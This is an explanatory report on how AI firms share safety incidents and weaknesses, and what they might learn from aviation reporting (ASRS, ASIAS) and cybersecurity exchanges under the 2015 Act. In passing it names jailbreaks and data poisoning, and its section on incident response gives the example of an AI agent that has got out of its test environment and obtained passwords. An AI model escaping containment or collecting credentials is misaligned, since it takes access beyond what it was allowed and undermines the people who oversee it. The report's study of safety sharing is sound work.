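# Industry codes of conduct and shared safety incident databases: how voluntary sharing among AI firms has worked in practice

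## What AI firms can share, and why they hold back

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) learn about its dangers largely from their own tests and failures. One company may discover that a certain phrasing gets its model to explain how to make a weapon. Its competitors train similar models by similar methods, so their models may well have the same weakness, and they could fix it sooner if someone told them. AI firms have promised, in codes of conduct and through industry bodies, to tell one another about safety incidents, weaknesses in their models and ways to fix them. Most of these promises are voluntary.

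The promises matter most among the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Under an agreement they signed in March 2025, six large developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) exchange safety and security information through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-funded non-profit. Many people in the field want more such sharing. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank possible improvements in AI security. The experts ranked information and incident sharing second in importance, behind a national policy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI systems, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The group was small, but the reasoning is easy to follow. When one organization discovers an attack or a failure, the others often don't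 hear about it until the same thing happens to them.

### What there is to share

The most obvious candidate is an incident, an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits set for it. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, mention a system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code and another that helped fraudsters steal $25.6 million. A near miss is an event that could have become a harmful incident but did not. (Usage varies, and Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents too.)

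Near misses are probably far more common than harmful incidents. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1 percent of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82 percent caused none, and a separate estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If AI is like medicine here, a firm that shares only its harmful incidents leaves out most of what it knows.

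A firm can also share a weakness before anything has gone wrong. The usual example is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Another is data poisoning, in which someone plants material in a model's training data to corrupt its behavior. Sharing weaknesses is riskier than sharing accounts of accidents, because attackers can use a leaked jailbreak. Weaknesses are also harder to repair than ordinary software bugs, because a model's failures are probabilistic and no single patch removes them.

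Threat information covers who is trying to steal or misuse a model, and how. Some of it is already public. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists reports that OpenAI published between February 2024 and June 2025 on subjects such as state-affiliated hackers and a covert Iranian influence operation.

The rest of what firms can share is safety techniques and test results. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists alignment methods (ways of getting a model to act as its developers intend), the measures labs use to evaluate models, and joint testing, in which one lab's testers may catch what another's missed. It also lists shared computing power and agreements to pause development, but these are agreements about what labs do, which raise harder legal questions than exchanging knowledge.

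All of this information goes out of date quickly. Gekker and colleagues point out that a vulnerability discovered today may be irrelevant within months, as models and the ways people use them change. A lesson that takes half a year to reach other firms may therefore be of little use to them.

### Sharing, reporting and response

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 12, 2026 issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between the three activities in its title. People often use "information sharing" and "incident reporting" interchangeably.

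| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Back and forth among the participants | One way, usually from a firm to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Joint learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight of safety across the field | Containing the damage and recovering from it |
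| Actors | Firms, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The firm's own teams and the parties affected |

The FMF's own work is an example of information sharing. According to its *Progress Update* of February 2026, its members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The European Union's AI Act provides an example of incident reporting. It requires providers to notify national regulators of "serious incidents", and lets them send a first notice and fill in the findings later. Incident response is what a lab does when, for example, its staff find that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) has got out of its test environment. They shut the agent down, cancel any passwords it has obtained and warn the owners of the systems it reached.

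Near misses and early warning signs seldom meet the threshold for a formal report, and the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) argues that they belong in voluntary channels. It also warns against making participation in a sharing forum trigger a legal duty to report, because firms would then tell the forum less. Two days after the brief appeared, the FMF stated that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting, in slides of the same title for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

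The FMF's members have a stake in this advice, since a broad reporting duty would burden them. But Wei and Heim, who studied nine safety-critical industries, came to a similar view on the main point. Systems that try both to learn from accidents and to hold firms responsible for them are rare because the two aims conflict. A firm that expects a fine will not volunteer its mistakes. Wei and Heim recommend a separate system for each aim, which is different from reducing firms' duties. They also cite a finding that mandatory reports of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general in the US cut consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10 percent.

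### Codes, agreements and databases

A code of conduct is a written set of promises that firms adopt voluntarily. An industry body may draft it, or a government may broker it. A recent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on September 29, 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories agreed in December on dates for carrying it out: an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the year, and a review by an independent committee of each company's board by January 31, 2027. None of these steps requires a company to share information with its competitors.

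Firms that promise in a code to share information still need a sharing agreement that sets out who receives it, what kinds of information are covered and how recipients may use it. The FMF's agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models or strengthening safeguards.

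A public incident database can operate without any agreement among firms. The best known, the AI Incident Database, takes submissions from the public and publishes them after filtering, so an event can appear there without the consent of the company involved. Wei and Heim note that most of the database's top contributors come from civil society, and that such databases often lack the information engineers would need to learn from an event.

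### Why a firm stays silent

A hypothetical example shows why an AI firm might hold back, though nobody has measured the real values. One of six competing labs learns a lesson from an accident with its model. The lesson is worth 10 to each of the five rivals, but the lab would lose 7 by sharing it, through legal review, embarrassment and possible liability. Sharing would leave the six labs better off by 43 in total (50 minus 7). But the lab that decides would bear the whole loss and receive none of the benefit, so it says nothing.

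Now suppose each of the six labs has such a lesson. If *z* of the other labs share theirs, a lab ends up with 10*z* − 7 by sharing its own and 10*z* by staying silent.

| Number of other labs that share | Result for a lab that shares | Result for a lab that stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | 20 |
| 5 | 43 | 50 |

A lab does better by 7 if it stays silent, whatever the others do. Every lab can work this out, so they all stay silent and get 0, when each would have got 43 if all had shared. Even if each rival's lessons were worth 100, a lab would still do better by 7 if it stayed silent, though the labs would together lose far more.

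The structure of the calculation comes from *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016), which models firms deciding whether to disclose security breaches. The model is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In a single round, the only equilibrium is for every firm to stay silent, since in any other outcome at least one firm would do better by changing its choice alone. The model assumes that a firm loses more by disclosing than it gains in trust and goodwill. In support, the paper cites two studies in which firms lost market value after announcing a breach. Those announcements were public, though, and a confidential message to five competitors should do less damage. The illustration also leaves out another motive for silence, which is that a firm that knows how to stop an attack may prefer to see it hit a rival, whose customers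 might then switch.

Labs have more reason to share when they expect to keep learning from one another. Suppose that every lab keeps finding new lessons, round after round, and that the others permanently cut off any lab they catch withholding. If withholding is always caught, it saves a lab 7 now but forfeits 43 in each later round. The lab will then share if it values a gain in the next round at 14 percent or more of the same gain today, which is a low bar. But rivals cannot see an accident that nobody told them about. If they notice only one silence in ten, and never accuse a lab wrongly, the threshold rises to about 62 percent, and a less patient lab will withhold. Naghizadeh and Liu prove that sufficiently patient firms can sustain sharing under imperfect monitoring if they have a rating system that judges each firm's reports or a platform where they compare their impressions of one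 another.

Suppose the burden on a firm of sharing an incident report is 7, made up of 3 for possible liability, 2 for legal review and 2 for embarrassment. A safe harbor, a legal rule that shields those who meet its conditions from liability or penalty, might remove the liability and half of the legal review, reducing the burden to 3. De-identification, which removes whatever would show who sent the report or whom it concerns, would remove the embarrassment and on its own reduce the burden to 5. With both in place, the burden would be 1.

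Even then, a firm does better in a single round by staying silent, but by 1 instead of 7, so much less is needed to make sharing worthwhile. A little goodwill, some useful advice from a rival's engineers, or weak reciprocity would be enough. With the difference at 1 and rivals still noticing only one silence in ten, the 62 percent falls to about 17 percent.

These remedies are hard to combine. If reports are anonymous, firms can't tell who has sent none, so they can't make sharing reciprocal. A central body can get around this by counting each firm's contributions while hiding which firm sent each report. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024), a survey of models of this kind, describes such an intermediary in the models with many firms, where a trusted third party collects, anonymizes and analyzes what the firms send.

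### The argument that sharing pays

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, sets out the conditions under which competing AI companies are likely to cooperate on safety. The companies need to trust one another and to gain a good deal by cooperating. A company that cooperates alone should lose little, and one that exploits the others should gain little. All of them should also stand to lose heavily if nobody cooperates. People who think that firms have their own reasons to share base their argument on this last condition, which is missing from the illustration.

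They argue that an accident at one firm damages the whole industry, because customers, investors and regulators often cannot tell careful firms from careless ones. There is decent evidence for this from the chemical industry. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, tracked the share prices of American chemical firms in the days after accidents at other companies' plants. Before the 1984 Bhopal disaster in India, an average accident cut the share prices of other firms with operations in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent. After Bhopal, the average drop was about 1.1 percent. Once the industry had adopted a code of conduct, Responsible Care, the effect became negligible.

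The American nuclear industry drew the same lesson from the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The founding chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." The industry set up the institute within the year, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear (Information) Power* describes how the institute collects problems and solutions from individual plants and shares them with the other owners.

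In the illustration, suppose that withholding a lesson raises the chance of a serious accident at a rival by 10 percentage points, and that such an accident would cost the lab that withheld it 100 in lost customers and new regulation. The lab's expected loss from withholding is 10, which is more than 7, so it will share even without reciprocity or legal protection. If the accident would cost it only 50, the expected loss is 5 and it will not share. Fear of a common disaster should therefore lead firms to share the most serious lessons first, and have the least effect on the minor near misses that make up most of what they could share.

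The fear also gives each firm less reason to act than it gives the industry as a whole. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the pace of development among three racing labs, each of which counts only its own share of the common hazard but keeps the whole gain from moving faster. The same reasoning applies to disclosure, since a lab that speaks up bears the full burden of doing so and prevents damage that would mostly have fallen on others. Barnett and King's results fit this rather well. They found no sign that members of Responsible Care enjoyed more protection than firms that had stayed out, which means that a chemical company could have the benefit without the effort. They take no position on whether effects of this size drove the firms to create the code.

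AI firms most often cite two obstacles to sharing. Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that restrain competition, and firms worry that a report will reveal trade secrets or supply evidence for a lawsuit. By September 2026 Anthropic had proposed a limited government antitrust waiver for safety coordination, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. OpenAI held that the labs could work together without one.

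## Aviation: confidential reports and pooled airline data

In October 1974, the crew of a United Airlines flight misunderstood an air traffic controller and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told their company, but there was no system for passing the news to other airlines (NASA, 2021). Six weeks later, on December 1, the crew of TWA flight 514 misunderstood a controller in the same way and hit the same mountain.

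The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, set up a voluntary reporting program within five months. On an early form, the FAA promised that anyone who reported an incident within five days would escape disciplinary action, except for reckless operations, gross negligence, willful misconduct, crimes and accidents. But pilots who reported their own mistakes were still admitting them to the agency that could suspend their licenses. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the current rules, explains that the agency expected the program to work much better if NASA received and analyzed the reports, because this would keep the people involved anonymous and so encourage more of them to report. NASA, the space agency, also does research on aviation and has no power to punish pilots. The two agencies signed an agreement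 in August 1975, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

### How a report travels

A pilot who mishears an altitude and descends 1,000 feet too low without causing any harm has ten days to send NASA a report if she wants protection from a penalty. The form takes about half an hour, and nearly everyone files it electronically. It has an identification strip for her name and contact details, and a space to describe what happened.

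NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the next steps. Two analysts, recruited from experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, read the report within five working days. They check it for crimes, accidents and urgent hazards, and if someone else has reported the same event, they combine the reports into one record. They classify every report roughly but choose only some for full analysis. During that analysis, an analyst may telephone the pilot to clarify her report.

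NASA then sends the time-stamped strip back to her as a receipt and keeps no copy. The analysts remove anything else that could identify her or the people she mentions, check their coding, enter the record in a database that anyone can search online, and destroy the original. Because the telephone call comes before the strip goes back, the analysts can question the pilot and still keep no record of who she was. They couldn't question her if she had reported through a fully anonymous hotline.

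If a report points to a continuing hazard, such as a misleading chart, NASA sends an alert, with names removed, to whoever can fix it, but it cannot order them to act. After a 2023 alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge so that pilots would not mistake the pavement for a taxiway in use. Another alert that year led the FAA to correct a chart that gave a different direction for a holding pattern than its controllers' version did. NASA chose these examples to show the system working. Between 2014 and 2023, it received about 928,000 reports and sent roughly 1,560 alerts, or about one for every 600 reports. The remaining reports are useful mainly as material for the database, a monthly newsletter and studies of subjects such as wake turbulence.

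### What the protection covers

The FAA promises not to ask NASA for anyone's report. A federal regulation also forbids the FAA to use the reports in enforcement, except where they concern crimes or accidents. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the confidentiality of the reporting system since NASA took it over.

The pilot also gets a waiver, which matters if the FAA learns of her mistake in some other way, for instance from a controller who saw it on radar. The FAA may still find that she broke a rule. But it will not fine her or suspend her license if she meets all of these conditions:

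- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal that she lacked the qualifications or competence to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation in an enforcement case during the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the day she became aware of it or should have. The returned strip is her proof.

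The scheme does not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA tells people not to send it reports of them. If it receives any, it forwards them with names included. Reports of crimes go to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates civil aviation accidents. If a pilot reports a deliberate violation that is neither a crime nor an accident, the report stays confidential but the pilot gets no waiver.

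### Pooling the airlines' data

ASRS depends on what individuals notice and choose to report. Airlines have since added programs that collect more information, and the FAA can observe some of them more closely than it can observe ASRS.

In safety action programs, which date from 1997, employees submit safety reports to their own airline. A committee of a manager, an FAA inspector and usually a union representative reads each report and decides by consensus whether to accept it. If the members cannot agree about an apparent violation, the inspector decides. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) says that the agency takes no action against an employee whose report is accepted, and that the airline may not use the report to discipline anyone. The employee may have to complete extra training to keep this protection. The committee excludes reckless and intentional violations. It also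 excludes reports that involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsehood, and in those cases both the FAA and the airline may use the full report against the employee. According to the FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs*, there are 767 safety action programs at 262 operators.

Flight-data monitoring can find safety problems without relying on anyone to report their own mistakes. Recorders on the aircraft log its speed, altitude and other measurements, and airline software looks for flights that went outside set limits, such as an approach that was too fast. The FAA's *Supporting Statement A*, a 2026 filing, counts 57 operators with approved programs and four awaiting approval. The airline analyzes the raw data itself. It must show its FAA inspectors the overall trends, without identities, at least every quarter, and nothing goes to the rest of the industry without its approval.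 Federal law lets the FAA refuse public requests for the data.

Much of this material goes into the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS), which the FAA and the industry launched in 2007. ASIAS began with seven airlines and now has more than 220 operators. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs research centers for the government, holds the airlines' data in de-identified form. The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2017) called MITRE a trusted third party that reassures operators with privacy concerns. Members agree to use the information only to improve safety. Since 2010, an airline has been able to compare its own record with an industry-wide figure without seeing any competitor's record.

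| Scheme | What it collects | Who can see identities | What others see |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Reports from individuals | NASA's analysts, until they remove them | De-identified records, open to the public |
| Safety action program | Reports from one airline's employees | The committee | De-identified lessons, for the airline and the FAA |
| Flight-data monitoring | Recordings from one airline's aircraft | The airline | Trends, for FAA inspectors |
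| ASIAS | Data from many operators and from government | Each airline, for its own flights | Industry-wide figures for members, and occasional public FAA warnings |

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a joint government and industry group, is the group that most often turns patterns in this data into safety measures. The first ASIAS study, finished in 2008, looked at the warnings that cockpit systems give when an aircraft is too close to the ground. One airline's warnings might look like a few bad approaches, but the pooled data could show whether crews from many airlines were getting them. CAST used the analysis to write three "safety enhancements", its term for agreed changes, and began adopting them in 2009. ASIAS then monitors the data to see whether such measures work.

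Analyzing pooled data can be slow. At Denver, aircraft approaching two parallel runways kept setting off collision warnings. In 2022 an FAA and industry team, using ASIAS analysis, had one of the approach paths angled away from the other, which ASIAS describes as the end of a decade-long effort. The work was still useful after ten years because the runways had not moved. Work on a weakness in an AI model would not stay useful that long if, as Gekker and colleagues warn may happen, the weakness became irrelevant within months. ASRS alerts are probably a better precedent for urgent AI warnings because they can start from a single report.

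CAST's members have also wanted more legal protection. AVweb's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* describes an FAA order that generally exempts from public information requests what outside participants tell CAST and its sister groups. The FAA proposed the order in August 2025 and has since made it final. The exemption covers reports, risk assessments and meeting records, but not crime, falsification or reckless conduct. The FAA reasoned that participants might otherwise withhold information.

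### What the numbers can show

ASRS has succeeded in getting people to report. It received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, projects about 126,000 a year, at a contract cost of around $3 million, or $24 a report. But about 107,000 of those are reports that employees file with their airlines, which forward them to ASRS. Some of the growth therefore comes from easier forwarding and is weak evidence that pilots have become more candid.

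The counts also don't measure how often incidents happen. Reports fell by 39 percent in 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet, so the drop doesn't show that flying became safer. The counts also depend on what people choose to report. *Trusting the Process*, a 2026 article by Pierobon, argues that voluntary systems work only if staff believe a report will bring a meaningful response. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking*, which examined 2,208 voluntary reports from commercial pilots in Europe, found that the number of reports varied with the kind of error behind the incident. Reports offered especially few lessons when a pilot had made a poor decision. The study found that confidentiality helped people learn from incidents, but it did not test whether accidents fell.

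On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) presents NTSB findings that illustrate these limits. Reporting systems held an average of just over 18 reports a year of close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport. Radar and other tracking data showed 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet, or about 67 a year, and nearly 800 a year within 1,000 feet. The measures differ, since pilots may not regard every such encounter as a close call, but anyone who relied on the reports alone would have badly underestimated how often aircraft came near each other.

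The reports explained causes well, describing controllers handling two jobs at once, radio problems and helicopters flying above the recommended altitude. Investigators found all of these again in the accident. Hardly anyone had connected this information. Price found that the people who needed the data had limited awareness of it, that there was no standard definition of a close encounter, and that helicopter operators did not know when they had set off an airliner's collision warning. The Army's own safety system contained no near misses in the area. Broderick reports in *FAA Data Did Not Flag Midair Collision Risks Before DCA Accident* that a key FAA risk tool had identified no near-midair collisions among more than 800 Washington incidents in the three years before the crash.

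The FAA was also supposed to review the helicopter routes every year. Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the agency could not document these reviews. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford accepted the general criticism, saying that the agency had enough data but failed to act on it (*Testimony of Bryan Bedford, FAA Administrator*). In November 2026, a National Academies review found that some of the weaknesses persisted (UA.News, *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington*, 2026).

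The case for the schemes as a whole usually rests on the accident record. CAST began in 1997, after two crashes the year before had killed 340 people, and aimed to cut the rate of fatal commercial accidents by 80 percent. Ten years later it reported a fall of 83 percent. Voluntary sharing can account for only part of that fall. ASRS had already been running for two decades when the decline began. ASIAS did not exist until the decline was over, and CAST did not adopt measures based entirely on ASIAS data, with no accident or incident to prompt them, until 2014. If the starting point includes 1996, some of the improvement may also be a return to the average after an unusually bad year.

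Airlines meanwhile bought better aircraft and improved their training, and the NTSB investigated accidents whether or not anybody volunteered information. ASRS covered the whole country from the start, so there is no group of American airlines without it for comparison. Other countries copied it at different times (Britain in 1982, Brazil in 1997, China in 2004), which might allow a comparison, but those countries were probably improving aviation safety in other ways too.

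Fatal accidents are also now too rare to show quickly whether sharing prevents them. The airline association IATA counted eight in 38.7 million flights worldwide in 2025, or about one in five million, according to CAPA's *ICAO*, a news brief. Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Warns of Rising Risk in Mixed-Use Airspace Near Busy Airports* (2026) gives 12 for the same year, presumably because it counts more kinds of flight. With numbers this small, a drop from eight to four could easily be luck. The corrected charts and redesigned approaches are better evidence that sharing helps, because each fix can be traced to a report or a pattern. No one knows how many accidents these fixes prevented, and the effect could be anywhere from modest to large.

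### Why it pays a pilot to report

A pilot has a selfish reason to use ASRS only because the FAA can punish her. Suppose the pilot who descended too low thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the FAA will hear of it from someone else and suspend her license for 30 days. Her expected loss is three days without work. Filing a report takes half an hour and removes that loss, and it can't hurt her because the FAA is not allowed to see it. If the FAA had no penalties, the waiver would be worth nothing to her, and she would report only out of conscience.

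The draft SAFE exchange for AI firms borrows from ASRS. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI insurance, recommends a voluntary, anonymized database modeled on ASRS at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, together with mandatory disclosure of severe incidents. Like NASA, the institute is a technical body without enforcement powers. But NASA could offer pilots an incentive to report only because the FAA could waive fines and suspensions. An AI database would need a partner with similar powers to offer firms a similar incentive.

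Aviation also had many people who could report. NASA describes its reporters as individuals, not businesses, and they hold licenses that a waiver can protect. An engineer at a frontier lab has no such license. Having many reporters also helps with anonymity, because one altitude mistake among thousands reveals little about who made it, whereas a de-identified report from one of six labs may be easy to trace. The model transfers to other industries at least to some extent. NASA runs a similar system for railroads at about the same annual cost and expects around 4,000 reports a year. Part of the gap between railroad and aviation reporting must come from the smaller number of people covered, since the railroad system is open only to railroads that have signed up.

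Finally, aviation had a public investigator, the NTSB, for the events that people would most like to hide. An airline cannot keep a crash quiet, and the NTSB publishes its account of the causes even if the companies and agencies involved object. ASRS could therefore concentrate on mistakes that had done no harm, where a promise of leniency is easier to defend. The NTSB can only recommend changes, but the FAA sometimes acts on its advice quickly. On March 11, 2025, the NTSB urged the FAA to close the helicopter route near Reagan National whenever airplanes were using the runway it crossed, and three days later the FAA removed that stretch of the route from its charts.

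## Cybersecurity: sector exchanges and the 2015 law that protects them

Companies do most of the reporting in cybersecurity, as they would among AI labs, whereas in aviation individuals do most of it. Many of these companies compete with one another, and they also face attackers. Criminals who have broken into one bank may try the same tools on the next, so a warning is most useful in the first few hours.

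American policy on exchanging such warnings dates from May 1998, when President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63. It dealt with attacks on critical infrastructure such as banking, telecommunications and the power grid, most of which belonged to private companies. The directive encouraged these companies to create an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) to gather, analyze and pass on warnings, and left the design to them. The center was to have no regulatory or law enforcement role, for much the same reason that the FAA handed its pilots' reports to NASA. The directive planned for one center, but the sectors built their own. The financial sector opened its center, FS-ISAC, in 1999, and others now serve industries such as electricity, health care and aviation.

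### How a warning travels between banks

FS-ISAC is a non-profit funded by its members' dues, which are higher for larger firms. It admits banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms, and its analysts study the information they submit. A member can submit a report under its name or anonymously, and an anonymous report could have come from any of thousands of members.

The sender also marks the report under the Traffic Light Protocol to set how widely recipients may share it. British officials devised this set of labels in the early 2000s, and FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the current version.

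| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals to whom the sender gives it |
| Amber + strict | People in the recipient's organization who need to know |
| Amber | The same people, and clients of the organization who need to know |
| Green | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

Suppose an employee at a bank opens an email attachment, and security software detects her computer contacting an unfamiliar server. The bank's security team finds malicious code in the attachment. The team now has several threat indicators, technical details that others can use to recognize the same attack. They include the server's address, the sender's address and the file's hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that identifies it.

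The team removes the employee's name and any customer information, marks the report green and sends it to FS-ISAC without naming the bank. An analyst there checks that the server isn't a legitimate service the attackers happened to use, looks for similar reports and adds an explanation. The center then sends its members a written alert and a machine-readable file. Another bank, which doesn't need to know who sent the warning, loads the file into software that blocks traffic to the server, perhaps within minutes. The software can also search old records for contact with the server, which would suggest that the attackers have already got in.

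The labels are a convention, and a center can enforce them only through its membership rules. Until 2015, no federal statute expressly protected the information exchange between companies that used them.

### From reassurance to a statute

According to the law firm Wiley's *FTC and DOJ Release Guidance on Antitrust Implications of Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2014), industry listed antitrust law among the risks that arguably discouraged companies from communicating about cyber threats. Lawyers had warned some firms that any exchange of information with competitors might raise antitrust concerns. The Justice Department had tried to settle the question as early as 2000, when it told a research institute for the electric power industry that it did not intend to challenge a plan to exchange cybersecurity information, but the worry persisted.

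On April 10, 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, issued a joint policy statement saying that they did not regard that law as a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing of threat information. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, they acknowledged that some companies hesitated to share such information, especially with competitors. The Benton Institute's *Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission Issue Antitrust Policy Statement* summarizes their reasoning, which was that threat information is usually technical and narrow. A bank can't work out what a rival will charge for a loan from a server's address, but sharing current or future prices, output and business plans might help the two banks collude. The National Law Review noted that the agencies also warned companies not to use an exchange as a cover for fixing prices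 or dividing up markets.

The statement did not end companies' legal doubts about sharing. Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) pointed out that it offered no liability protection or safe harbor, the main reasons companies had supported legislation. Such guidance tells companies how the agencies intend to use their discretion. It can persuade a court, but it does not stop a private party or a state from suing. The statement also covered only antitrust, and a bank's lawyers could worry just as much about customers' privacy claims or a journalist's request for government-held records.

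Congress went further in December 2015 with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (the 2015 Act). It allows companies to share two kinds of information with one another and with the government, whatever other laws might say. These are cyber threat indicators, such as the server address in the example, and defensive measures, such as a rule that blocks it. The text in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* and a summary of the Act in Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) set out these protections:

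- Companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, or by helping one another to prevent, investigate or limit an attack. Price-fixing, dividing up markets and exchanging customer lists remain illegal.
- Courts must promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a company for sharing or receiving this information, provided that it followed the Act.
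- Federal, state and local governments do not have to release the shared information under public-records laws.
- A company that gives information to the federal government keeps its trade secret protection and its legal privileges.
- State and local governments may not use a shared indicator to regulate a company's lawful activity, although it may inform their rules on cybersecurity.

In return, a company must remove, by hand or with software, any personal information that it knows is there and that is not directly related to the threat. It must also guard the indicators against unauthorized access and obey any lawful restriction the sender placed on them. The duty to obey restrictions probably gives a Traffic Light label more force than it had as a convention, at least when the label is attached to an indicator.

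The Act also keeps the exchange voluntary. Under the U.S. Code, nothing in the Act permits a federal agency to demand information from a company, or to make a contract or grant conditional on sharing it. Nor does the Act let an agency withhold indicators from a company because the company has contributed none. This last limit makes free-riding harder to deter, because the threat of being cut off can make sharing worthwhile for competing firms. The government's scheme lacks that threat, but private groups can still use it. The Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange intelligence, makes contributing a condition of membership.

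### Two lapses and a deadline on December 11

Congress gave the Act a ten-year term, which ended on September 30, 2025, just before a government shutdown. The Act lapsed for six weeks, until a spending bill revived it on November 12. It lapsed again after January 30, 2026, and President Trump signed another extension on February 3. According to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), an article from Wiley Rein, that extension applied retroactively from the original expiry date, so it covered companies that had kept sharing during the lapses. In September, Congress extended the Act a third time, into December.

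As of December 5, 2026, the Act is in force and due to expire on December 11. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the House has passed a defense bill that would extend the Act through 2035, and that 35 business associations have asked congressional leaders to keep the provision. The Senate has not passed its own version. Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026) reports that on December 3 Senate Majority Leader John Thune began moving a package that would fund the government and might also include the defense bill. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House budget office is preparing for another stopgap, to March 31. Earlier stopgaps have also extended the Act, so another short extension seems more likely than a long lapse, but Congress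 has not yet approved one.

The obstacle to a long renewal is a dispute over online speech, which has little to do with threat sharing. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible, wants an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Paul of confusing the Act with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which has the same initials. Paul blames the agency for influencing what social media companies removed. He will lose the chair in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate.

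The lapses offer a rough test of how much the legal protection matters. If companies shared only because of the Act, sharing should have fallen sharply in October 2025. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) concluded that the effect seemed limited. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call a year after the original expiry that he had not seen "too much change", but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or sharing more.

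This is weak evidence, since the gaps were short and companies could expect Congress to fill them. But Daniel's distinction is plausible. A bank that has exchanged indicators for a decade has trained staff, working software and lawyers who are used to the practice, so a brief lapse changes little. A company deciding whether to start has none of these, and legal uncertainty may be enough to make it wait. Most AI labs are closer to that company than to the bank, so they may need legal certainty more than banks now do.

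### What the government's scheme shared

The 2015 Act also required the Department of Homeland Security to build a way for companies to send indicators to the government. In 2016 the department created Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which CISA now runs free of charge. A participant's computer sends an indicator over an encrypted connection. Software flags anything that may be personal information, and an analyst removes it if it is not directly related to the threat. CISA then sends the indicator to the other participants in machine-readable form. It tells other federal agencies which company supplied the indicator only if the company agrees. CISA also adds its own indicators from commercial and declassified material.

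The department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, has reviewed the scheme five times. The figures below come from the latest review, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (DHS OIG, 2025).

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
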